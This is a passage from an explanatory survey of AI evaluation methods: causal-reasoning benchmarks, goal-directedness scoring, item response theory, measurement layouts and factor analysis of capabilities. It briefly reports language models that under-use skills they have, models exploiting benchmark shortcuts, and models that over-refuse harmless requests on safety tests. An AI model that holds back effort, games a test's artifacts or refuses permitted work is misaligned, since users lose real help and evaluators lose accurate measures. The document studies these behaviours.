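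*P*(pass | not tutored) = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

Tutored pupils pass less often. To predict what would happen if the school tutored everybody or nobody, we must weight the two groups by their shares of the whole school. Pearl denotes such an intervention by "do".

*P*(pass | do(tutoring)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

*P*(pass | do(no tutoring)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

The right answer is therefore "no" to the association question and "yes" to the intervention question. The calculation relies on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what affects what. Here, last year's struggles affect both tutoring and passing, and tutoring affects passing.

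A computer can produce such questions in bulk. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), CLadder, a benchmark that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, combines a causal graph with a type of question and some probabilities, calculates the answer, and uses a template to put everything into words. Some questions use nonsense words, as in "zory affects gwet", so that a model can't rely on facts it has learned about coffee or smoking. Generating new questions also makes it harder to succeed by memorising old ones.

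*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) reports that GPT-4 originally scored 70.4% overall and 62.1% on counterfactuals, and that Qwen3, a reasoning model, later scored 84.2% and 71.5%. In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among those admitted. The model must decide whether talent affects effort in this group. The answer is no, because the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, among whom those with less talent had to work harder to get in.

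Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that recent reasoning models regularly score above 90% on CLadder. But they found that the question generator leaves clues in its questions. Many questions about interventions give two probabilities, and a model can answer by checking which is larger and whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no causal theory, on superficial features of the text, and it got 87% right.

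They then removed the causal graph and background from the questions, and accuracy across five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This alone does not prove that the models used illegitimate shortcuts, because comparing the two probabilities is the correct causal method if a question involves no hidden common cause, and one might reasonably assume that there is none. However, the models also scored 11 to 21 points above chance after Clarke and colleagues removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, which causal reasoning can't explain. Models may have learned patterns in the generator's questions from copies of CLadder in their training data, which would help them even on newly generated questions.

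Leading models also scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a separate set of yes/no counterfactual questions, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill at CLadder doesn't carry over. I'm a little more cautious, because scores so uniformly close to guessing could also mean that the models read CounterBench's questions differently from its designers. However, *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a different set of causal problems and reports that its gains carried over to four other benchmarks, including CLadder.

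Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the generator secret, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public questions. Designers could also include more questions like the tutoring one, where comparing the observed pass rates gives the wrong answer. They would need to mix these with questions where the comparison gives the right answer, or models could learn to always choose the opposite of what the comparison suggests.

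### Goal-directedness

A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or may simply not use the skills it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. That makes it a tendency, not a capability, but measuring it requires an estimate of what the model can do:

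GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>skills</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>)

*R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average result, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the average result of acting at random, and *R*<sub>skills</sub> is the result we would expect if the model fully used its skills. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its skills allow.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every reading has a random error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first had each model separately estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task thousands of times, adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is *R*<sub>skills</sub>.

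With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm. The results for these two models are invented.

| | Predicted from its skills | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise but careless | 16.8 cm | 16.2 cm | 0.67 |
| Imprecise but diligent | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.00 |

The careless model would score higher on performance because it builds the taller tower. But it could do better with the skills it already has, while the diligent model would need to get better at measuring.

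Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their skills. All took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than performance on one puzzle.

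Long conversations can make models perform worse, so Everitt and colleagues also led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length alone did not explain the shortfall.

The method assumes that models try hard on the separate steps. If a model is as careless on the steps as on the whole task, the formula counts its carelessness as a lack of skill and the score comes out too high. The method also assumes that the model understands how the steps fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that models nearly always understood this, although on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A model may also have learned other goals in training, such as keeping its answers short.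 It might then stop measuring to keep its answer short rather than because it lacks direction.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with a search for goal-related information in a model's internal activity. This resembles what Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi model.

### The limits of formal models

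A precise definition makes mistakes easier to find, even when a formal model defines the wrong thing, as with STEER's standard for valuing money. Beckmann and colleagues could rerun the compression test, changing one part at a time, and find that its score depended heavily on the length of the journey. If the original claim had been only that transformers lack "spatial understanding", it would have been much harder to say what evidence would count against it.

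The definitions can also be too strict. Under the strictest one, a model has recovered a map only if it can produce every legal route and no illegal ones. Every language model would fail this test, because language models give every possible move at least a tiny probability. Vafa and colleagues therefore counted a move as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

Even so, a single error can make a model fail on a long route. If a model accepts each legal move 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will accept a whole 10-move route about 90% of the time, but a 50-move route only about 61% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report such scores separately by route length. To check whether occasional errors could explain their reconstructed map, Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map looked much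 closer to Manhattan. This rules out evenly scattered errors as the explanation, but not the cause that Beckmann and colleagues found, since the model's errors cluster where it has lost track of its position.

It is also unclear how far results from simplified settings apply elsewhere. Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is relying on finite automata, although they expect the basic ideas to extend to more complicated worlds. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder supplies the causal graph and all the numbers. A headteacher who wants to know whether tutoring works has to find out what else affects the results, and may lack data on those factors. Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness using only toy blocks, and would like to see it measured on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Success in a simplified setting is therefore weak evidence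 of success in a messy one, though failure is more informative if the system understood the task.

Many capabilities, such as good writing, creativity, business strategy and "reasoning" in general, have no agreed theory. Logic, probability, causal inference and games with fixed rules do have theories that can determine the right answer, even if people disagree about when to apply them.

Sometimes a theory covers one part of a capability. For the hospital's assistant, for instance, decision theory gives a rule about when to send an ambulance. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, *m* the harm from missing one, and *f* the cost of an unnecessary trip, the assistant should send an ambulance when

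*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, a patient should be sent there when the chance of an emergency is above 1%. An evaluator could use this threshold to calculate the right decision for any case with known odds, but the hospital would first have to decide how bad each mistake is. The formula can't be used to judge whether a frightened patient would understand the advice, so evaluators still depend on experts' marks, and any patterns they can find in those marks, for that.

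## How are several abilities estimated from test answers?

Evaluators first record the answers in a *response matrix*, a table with a row for each test-taker, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. The usual percentage score is the average of a row. Item response theory uses the whole table to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty.

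The simplest version is the Rasch model, which applies the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index to single items:

*P*(right) = σ(θ − *b*)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is again 50%. One more point of ability raises the chance to 73%, and one point less lowers it to 27%.

Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a system gets the first two right and the third wrong. The chance of that pattern is

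σ(θ + 1) × σ(θ) × (1 − σ(θ − 1))

which is 0.27 if θ is 0, 0.32 if θ is 1, and 0.23 if θ is 2. It peaks when θ is about 0.8, so that is the estimate. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, and software estimates them together with the abilities from many test-takers' answers.

Under the Rasch model, two systems that get the same number of items right on the same test always get the same ability estimate, so the model adds little to a ranking by average score. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.99 between Rasch abilities and average scores on one dataset, and the two measures ranked the language models identically. The Rasch model is more useful when systems have answered different items, because 70% on a hard set can be evidence of more ability than 80% on an easy one.

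### Discrimination and guessing

Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones better than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, *a*, which does the same job as a benchmark's slope in the Epoch index. The three-parameter model adds a guessing rate, *c*, the chance of a right answer from someone with very little ability:

*P*(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

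The table shows the chance of success on three items of difficulty 1.

| Item | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low discrimination (*a* = 0.5), no guessing | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| High discrimination (*a* = 2), no guessing | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| High discrimination, four answer options (*c* = 0.25) | 34% | 63% | 91% |

More parameters don't always help. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these models using results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so the Rasch model fitted poorly. Adding a guessing rate improved the fit on only one benchmark, and on none by a stricter criterion. This is unsurprising, since the tests mostly ask for written replies. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) covered a wider range of language-model benchmarks and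 also found no consistent gain from adding parameters.

Discrimination is hard to estimate from few test-takers. If every system above some ability happens to pass an item and every system below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, used one half to find the 25 most discriminating items of the benchmark AdvBench, and used the other to check them. On average, the items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. The share rose to 68% after the researchers added a *prior*, an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which values are plausible.

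In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding items makes the ability estimates more accurate but does little for the estimates of discrimination and difficulty. Testing more items therefore can't replace testing more systems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that the classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings when there were few systems or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

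### When a strong skill can make up for a weak one

All these models assume that one ability is enough to explain the answers. Briggs, in *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, calls this assumption strong and sometimes indefensible, because a reading test might depend on vocabulary, sentence processing and comprehension of whole passages.

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities. The most common form adds them up:

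*P*(right) = σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *b*)

The weights *a*₁ and *a*₂, also called loadings, set how much the item depends on each ability. A strong skill can make up for a weak one here, so psychologists call the model *compensatory*. If an item needs both skills, a product is more suitable:

*P*(right) = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

Suppose a system has an ability of 2 on one skill and 0 on another. In the sum model, with weights of 1 and a total difficulty of 1, its chance of success is σ(2 + 0 − 1), or 73%. In the product model, with a difficulty of 0.5 on each skill, its chance is σ(1.5) × σ(−0.5), or 0.82 × 0.38, which is about 31%.

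| Abilities | Sum model | Product model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 73% | 31% |
| 1 and 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 4 and 0 | 95% | 37% |

The sum model gives the first two systems the same chance of success, while the product model gives the balanced one a higher chance. Raising the strong skill from 2 to 4 nearly guarantees success in the sum model but hardly helps in the product model, because the weak skill keeps the chance below 38%.

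The sum model suits tasks that can be solved in more than one way, such as a physics problem where a student can either remember a formula or derive it. The product model suits word problems, where a system has to set up the calculation and then carry it out. A developer who used the wrong model could spend months improving the wrong skill.

### Skills marked by experts

Experts can add their knowledge of test items to the statistical analysis with a *Q-matrix*, a table that marks which skills each item needs. Here is one for three arithmetic items.

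| Item | Formulation | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Work out 12 × 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Write down the calculation for a babysitter's pay, without doing it | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Work out a babysitter's pay | 1 | 1 |

Models that use such a table to infer which skills a test-taker has are called cognitive diagnosis models. The simplest is DINA (short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate"), in which a test-taker either has a skill or lacks it:

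*P*(right) = 1 − *s* if the test-taker has every skill the item needs, and *g* otherwise

The slip rate *s* is the chance of a careless mistake, and *g* is the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2, and all four combinations of the two skills are equally likely beforehand. The chance of getting item 1 right and the other two wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 for a system that can only calculate, and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128 for one with neither skill. Dividing each combination's chance by the total for all four gives the first column of probabilities below.

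| Skills | Only item 1 right | Items 1 and 2 right |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 8% |
| Calculation only | 79% | 36% |
| Formulation only | 2% | 36% |
| Both | 1% | 20% |

A system that gets only item 1 right can probably calculate but not formulate. A system that gets the first two items right but the third wrong is much harder to interpret. It may have guessed one of the first two correctly or slipped on the third, and an evaluator would need more items to find out.

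DINA is crude because it assumes that someone with one of two necessary skills does no better on an item than someone with neither, and that people either have a skill, such as calculation, or lack it entirely. A related model, DINO, assumes that any one of the marked skills is enough.

Filling in the Q-matrix is usually harder than the statistics. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the table to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 and describes building it by hand as the main obstacle to using these models at scale. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) had experts mark the skills for a test of financial language models. *SkillEval* (2026) instead had GPT-4o-mini list the skills needed for 9,523 items. The model produced 13,276 different labels, so *SkillEval* had to group similar ones before estimating abilities.

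Both the labels and the grouping affect what the resulting abilities mean. Software can also adjust a Q-matrix to fit the answers better, but *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement* (2026) points out that an algorithm cannot explain the misconception behind an error. It would make sense for experts to check a sample of the automatic labels, as they would with an automated grader.

### Measurement layouts

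A Q-matrix records whether an item needs a skill, but not how much of it. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) added that information in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. To build what they call a *measurement layout*, experts draw a graph of how a task's features and a system's abilities combine to produce success, and write a formula for each step. Given a system's results, software then finds the abilities that would make those results likely.

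They first tried it on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents search for a reward in a simulated 3D arena. An agent has to see the reward and reach it, so the layout multiplies two chances:

*P*(sees it) = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

*P*(reaches it) = σ(navigation ability − distance + effect of any left or right bias)

A reward directly behind the agent counts as 1.5 times as far away. The layout also allows for random noise. Navigation ability has the same units as distance, so an unbiased agent with a navigation ability of 3 has a 50% chance of reaching a reward 3 units in front of it.

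Burden and colleagues estimated profiles for 68 agents from their results on 69 tasks. The agent ocorcoll-AI succeeded on 39% of tasks and cocel on 36%, but apparently for different reasons.

| Agent | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ocorcoll-AI | 1.65 ± 0.90 | 0.31 ± 0.27 |
| cocel | 0.25 ± 0.24 | 1.07 ± 0.51 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. For agents with success rates between 20% and 70%, the profiles also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the overall success rate did. Agents near 0% or 100% fail or succeed on almost every task, so there is little variation to predict.

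A measurement layout can measure one system without data from others, because its scale comes from the tasks. In item response theory, testing a new group of systems can change the estimates for the systems already tested.

Nobody knew the agents' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues set up a second test using simulated agents whose abilities were known. It concerned object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Team A simulated the results of 30 agents with chosen strengths and weaknesses. Team B had to draw a layout and infer the agents' profiles without knowing those choices.

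In one kind of task, a reward drops behind a barrier and the agent must choose the right ramp to reach it. Other tasks keep the reward visible, which helps distinguish a lack of object permanence from trouble with ramps or lava.

Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly, and did especially well with those that had one specific weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, and 0.28 across all 30. One of the other agents had object permanence only in tasks modelled on hiding food under cups. The layout did not include the type of task, and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms. Team B therefore attributed the agent's failures in other tasks to a lack of object permanence and trouble with platforms.

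Team B also failed to detect two "fraudsters", agents that went to the place where the reward had last been visible. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks, and Team B's estimates put both at the very top of the object-permanence scale, with a standard deviation of only about 3% of the scale's range. Their strategy failed in one type of task, where it led into lava, but there were only 36 of those tasks, compared with 359 cup tasks that tested object permanence.

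### Why the data allow several answers

In a measurement layout, experts decide what each ability means before estimation starts. Without such decisions, a sum model with several abilities has infinitely many solutions that fit equally well.

Suppose a system has a maths ability of 2 and a language ability of 0. We could instead describe it by the total of the two, which is 2, and the difference between them, which is also 2. Maths ability is then half the total plus half the difference, and language ability is half the total minus half the difference. A maths item that had a weight of 1 on maths would have weights of ½ on the total and ½ on the difference, and a language item would have weights of ½ and −½. Every predicted chance of success would stay the same, so answers to these items could not show whether an analyst should report "maths" and "language" or "general ability" and "a leaning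 towards maths".

Statisticians call this freedom *rotation* because it amounts to turning the axes. Analysts need constraints to choose one solution. A Q-matrix sets some weights to zero. Another option is to ban negative weights, which would rule out the second description above. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the rotation in which each benchmark depends mainly on one ability, and allowed the abilities to be correlated. These choices affect what the abilities mean, so evaluators should report them with the results.

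The product model does not allow this kind of rotation because each skill has its own curve. But it has a separate difficulty for each skill on every item, so it takes more data to estimate.

### A four-axis version of the Epoch index

Sparse data make the problem worse, as researchers found when they extended the Epoch index to four abilities in September 2026 so they could put people and AI systems on the same scales. Most people score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many language models do the opposite. A single ability score can't account for both results.

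The researchers used a sum model with no negative weights and a fixed guessing rate for each benchmark. They treated nine levels of human skill, from an average person to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. They also tried a product model, but its estimates did not converge.

Only 6% of the table of scores was filled, which left about six scores per test-taker for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the software produced two different sets of axes. The researchers then added two priors:

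- A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as its members.
- A new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the one before, though the data can override this.

The first prior alone did not resolve the disagreement. With both priors, all the runs agreed on four axes, which the researchers named fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. With three axes instead of four, the runs still split into two groups.

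The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single-axis version, by about 1,000 ± 33 points on the researchers' measure. The priors accounted for only about 107 ± 18 points of that gain. They mattered more for determining what the axes were than for predicting scores.

Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human levels differently, although both groups of runs described the scores equally well.

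| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | The best AI systems have probably passed the average person but not experts | They are still below the average person |
| Agentic tasks | They are about level with a skilled generalist | They will soon have passed every human level |
| Science | They have passed every human level | The same |

The science result is therefore the most secure of the three, though it depends heavily on benchmarks that, as the researchers acknowledge, favour broad recall over the ability to do research. People appear to be ahead on the legacy axis, but nobody had run the tests that best define it on a frontier model, so those models' positions came mostly from the priors.

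### What separate questions reveal

The four-axis index uses one score per benchmark, so it can't show whether a benchmark mixes different kinds of question. Ai2's BenchMIRT can, because it uses the answers to individual questions. Ai2 found the same two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, each time it repeated the analysis from scratch.

At least one other safety test besides BBQ depended on reasoning. The table gives only the size of each correlation, not its direction.

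| Safety test | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.89 | 0.21 | It tests dangerous knowledge |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 | Half of it tests whether models refuse harmless requests |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 | Most models already do well, with an average score of 92% |

WMDP has questions on subjects such as biology and hacking. In Ai2's version, a model scores well if it refuses to answer or lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so a high score alone doesn't show which is the case. Models with stronger general reasoning tended to get lower scores.

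Two other benchmarks, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, each had a correlation of 0.90 with safety, but separating their questions shows that neither is purely a safety test. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, were much less closely related to safety than its other questions. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 250 are harmless requests that a model should answer, and results on those were more closely related to reasoning.

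BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would get a held-out question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the model's average score on that benchmark. The average was slightly better for ranking models on randomly held-out questions, so the extra dimension is useful for understanding what a model gets right and wrong, but not for ranking models.

When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed only safety benchmarks, they still found several abilities. A single safety dimension would hide the trade-off between two of the benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench, because models that refused more harmful requests also refused more harmless ones.

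### How to put error bars on a profile

The error in an ability estimate depends on how informative the items are for that particular system. In the two-parameter model, an item contributes

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

and the standard error of the ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. If *a* is 1, an item that the system has a 50% chance of getting right contributes 0.25. One that it has a 98% chance of getting right contributes only 0.02, so it takes about 13 such items to provide as much information. The three-item test at the start of this section gave an ability of 0.8. Its items contribute 0.58 in total, so the standard error is about 1.3 and the 95% interval runs from roughly −1.8 to 3.4. Using 100 times as many items of the same kind would cut the standard error to 0.13.

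Adaptive tests save time by choosing each item to suit the current estimate of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items predicted full scores on three benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random choice did as well as adaptive choice or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

A profile needs enough items for each ability, preferably including some that depend on little else. Suppose every item in a test depends equally on formulation and calculation. Under the sum model, the answers can determine the total of the two abilities precisely, but not how it divides between them. The standard error might be 0.6 for each ability, 0.2 for their total and 1.2 for their difference. Separate error bars for the two abilities would not show how uncertain the difference is, so evaluators who want to compare them should also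 report its error.

The same applies to comparisons between systems. If the errors for the two Animal-AI agents are independent and follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true, ocorcoll-AI has about a 93% chance of being better at navigation, and cocel has about a 91% chance of having better vision. These probabilities are easier to use than two pairs of overlapping intervals.

The standard error formula treats the items' difficulty and discrimination as known. To include the uncertainty in those too, evaluators can repeat the whole analysis on random samples of systems and items, or use Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of abilities and item properties instead of a single best one. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) uses several standard checks on such an analysis, including whether separate runs agree. If the runs reach two different solutions,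 as in the four-axis index, publishing both is better than averaging them, because the average may fit the data worse than either.

Evaluators can then test the intervals on held-out scores, about 90% of which should fall inside the 90% intervals. The four-axis index's intervals were wider than necessary, which is safer than being too narrow.

Even a well-tested interval can mislead if the statistical model is wrong. One warning sign is a system that fails easy items but passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told language models to be extremely cautious on only some items of a safety test. A check for improbable answer patterns flagged at least 80% of these runs, but also 10% of normal models. When the instruction applied to every item, the check flagged only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model's answers look much like those of a model with higher ability.

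The estimates for the two fraudster agents in the object-permanence test were wrong but had narrow error bars, and more cup tasks would only have narrowed them further. Burden and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tasks where heading for the reward's last visible position leads an agent into the lava.

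## How many separate abilities do AI systems have?

The four-axis index's designers chose the number of axes themselves. Analysts who want to estimate the number from data usually start with factor analysis, which looks for unobserved variables, or factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. The table gives the correlations between four of the tests: GSM8K's word problems, a set of questions on statistics and algebra, and two history tests with long reading passages.

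| | Statistics and algebra | European history | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Statistics and algebra | | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| European history | | | 0.97 |

Suppose one general ability affects all four scores, and everything else that affects a score is peculiar to one test. Each test then has a loading λ, which is its correlation with the general ability, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

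*r*<sub>*ij*</sub> = λ<sub>*i*</sub>λ<sub>*j*</sub>

For statistics and algebra, λ² is 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.68, or 0.94, so the loading λ is 0.97. The loadings for GSM8K and European history must then each be about 0.825, and the loading for US history must be about 0.81 to match its correlations with the two maths tests.

With these loadings, the two history tests should correlate at 0.825 × 0.81, or 0.67, but they correlate at 0.97. One factor reproduces the other five correlations almost exactly, but the history tests must have something else in common, perhaps their long passages or the knowledge of history they require. An analyst could add a second factor to represent it.

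All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed a general factor of intelligence. A single ability that helps on every test would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Any table of positive correlations has a main component to which every test contributes positively, so finding one adds no evidence for a general ability.

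The component's size is more informative. A general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores, compared with 66% in Ilić and Gignac's data. They suggest that their narrow choice of tests, which included no spatial ones, may have inflated the figure. Many of the tests were also very long, which reduces the random error that weakens correlations.

### One factor, three or eight

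Ilić and Gignac expected to find four abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but their four-ability model gave negative variances for two of them, which is impossible. A model with only one factor fitted the data poorly. They settled on a model with a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests, including the two history tests.

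*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The bias test BBQ was among the tests most strongly associated with the reasoning factor. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports only one, which accounts for 75% of the variation.

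| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for choosing the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | A general factor and a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variation | Eight factors |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor |

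Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls the second dimension in Epoch's data "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common among Claude models. Ho and colleagues summarise that profile as strong coding but poor vision and maths.

### Why the counts differ

Adding a factor nearly always improves the fit a little, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Kaiser's rule keeps a factor that accounts for more variation than one average test. Parallel analysis keeps a factor that accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The Hull method selects the number of factors that best balances fit and simplicity. None of these methods is conclusive, and research that Ilić and Gignac cite found that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

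In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70% of the variation, but parallel analysis allows up to three factors. One could fairly describe the same dataset as showing either "a dominant general ability" or "three abilities".

Analysts also choose whether factors may correlate. Burnell and colleagues allowed this, and their comprehension and reasoning factors correlated at 0.51. Maimon and colleagues required uncorrelated factors, which spreads any general ability across several of them. Some of their eight factors also have only weak loadings. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so that factor accounts for only about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in scores on the task most closely related to it.

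Maimon and colleagues found largely the same eight factors after removing 30% of the models. When they reduced the number of factors to six or seven, some skills merged or disappeared. These results show that the eight-factor solution is stable, but not that eight is the right number. They describe the choice of eight as a balance between statistical support and ease of interpretation.

The choice of tests matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor came from four tasks that measure how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text, and it would have disappeared without them. Nobody could have found that Claude models were weak at vision without tests that use images.

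The results also depend on which models are included. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models, so it can't detect a skill that every model has or that none has. A skill can therefore produce a factor one year and not the next because all the new models have learned it. Part of Claudiness may be disappearing for this reason. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the maths scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, a smaller gap than for earlier Claude models. If the gap closes, maths will no longer help to distinguish Claude models from others, but this won't mean that maths and coding have become the same ability.

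A wide range of release dates has the opposite effect and makes separate skills look alike. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills have nothing to do with each other among models released at the same time, but both improve from year to year. If the shared trend has variance *T* and each skill has variance *S* around it, their correlation across all the models is

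*r* = *T* / (*T* + *S*)

If *T* is three times *S*, the correlation is 0.75. That is close to the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across 17 benchmarks, so a correlation of this size could arise without any general ability. Scores on benchmarks from different categories correlated nearly as strongly (0.68) as scores on benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

### Separating size from capability

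Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so size could also make separate abilities look like one. Kearns examined this with 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. A curve based only on the number of parameters (a model's adjustable values) accounted for 47% of the differences in models' scores on that factor.

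Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which separates size, capability and measurement error. For a single capability, it amounts to

capability = *w* × ln(size) + *u*

score = λ × capability + *e*

Here *w* sets how much the capability grows with size, and *u* is how far a model's capability is above or below what its size suggests, so two models of the same size can have different capabilities. The error *e* covers whatever affects only a model's result on one task, such as trouble with the wording, so one bad result need not mean a low capability. The full version has five capabilities, each with its own *w* and *u*, and adds up their contributions to each score. Kearns first converts the scores to log odds and corrects them for guessing.

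In this statistical model, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first had high loadings on tasks like counting objects, the second on detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third on tracking objects as they change places. The third was mostly present in the largest AI models. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size.

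The results don't fully support that conclusion. When Kearns converted the scores to log odds but left out model size, the three factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The conversion split up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed the split. All three factors also still rose with size.

A more direct check removed the part of each task's scores that model size could predict. This cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains. Some of the remaining correlation could still come from shared progress, since a newer model can have better training than an older one of the same size.

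Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, the procedure was:

1. Estimate every model's capabilities from the other 18 tasks.
2. Learn how those capabilities relate to the held-out task, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it.
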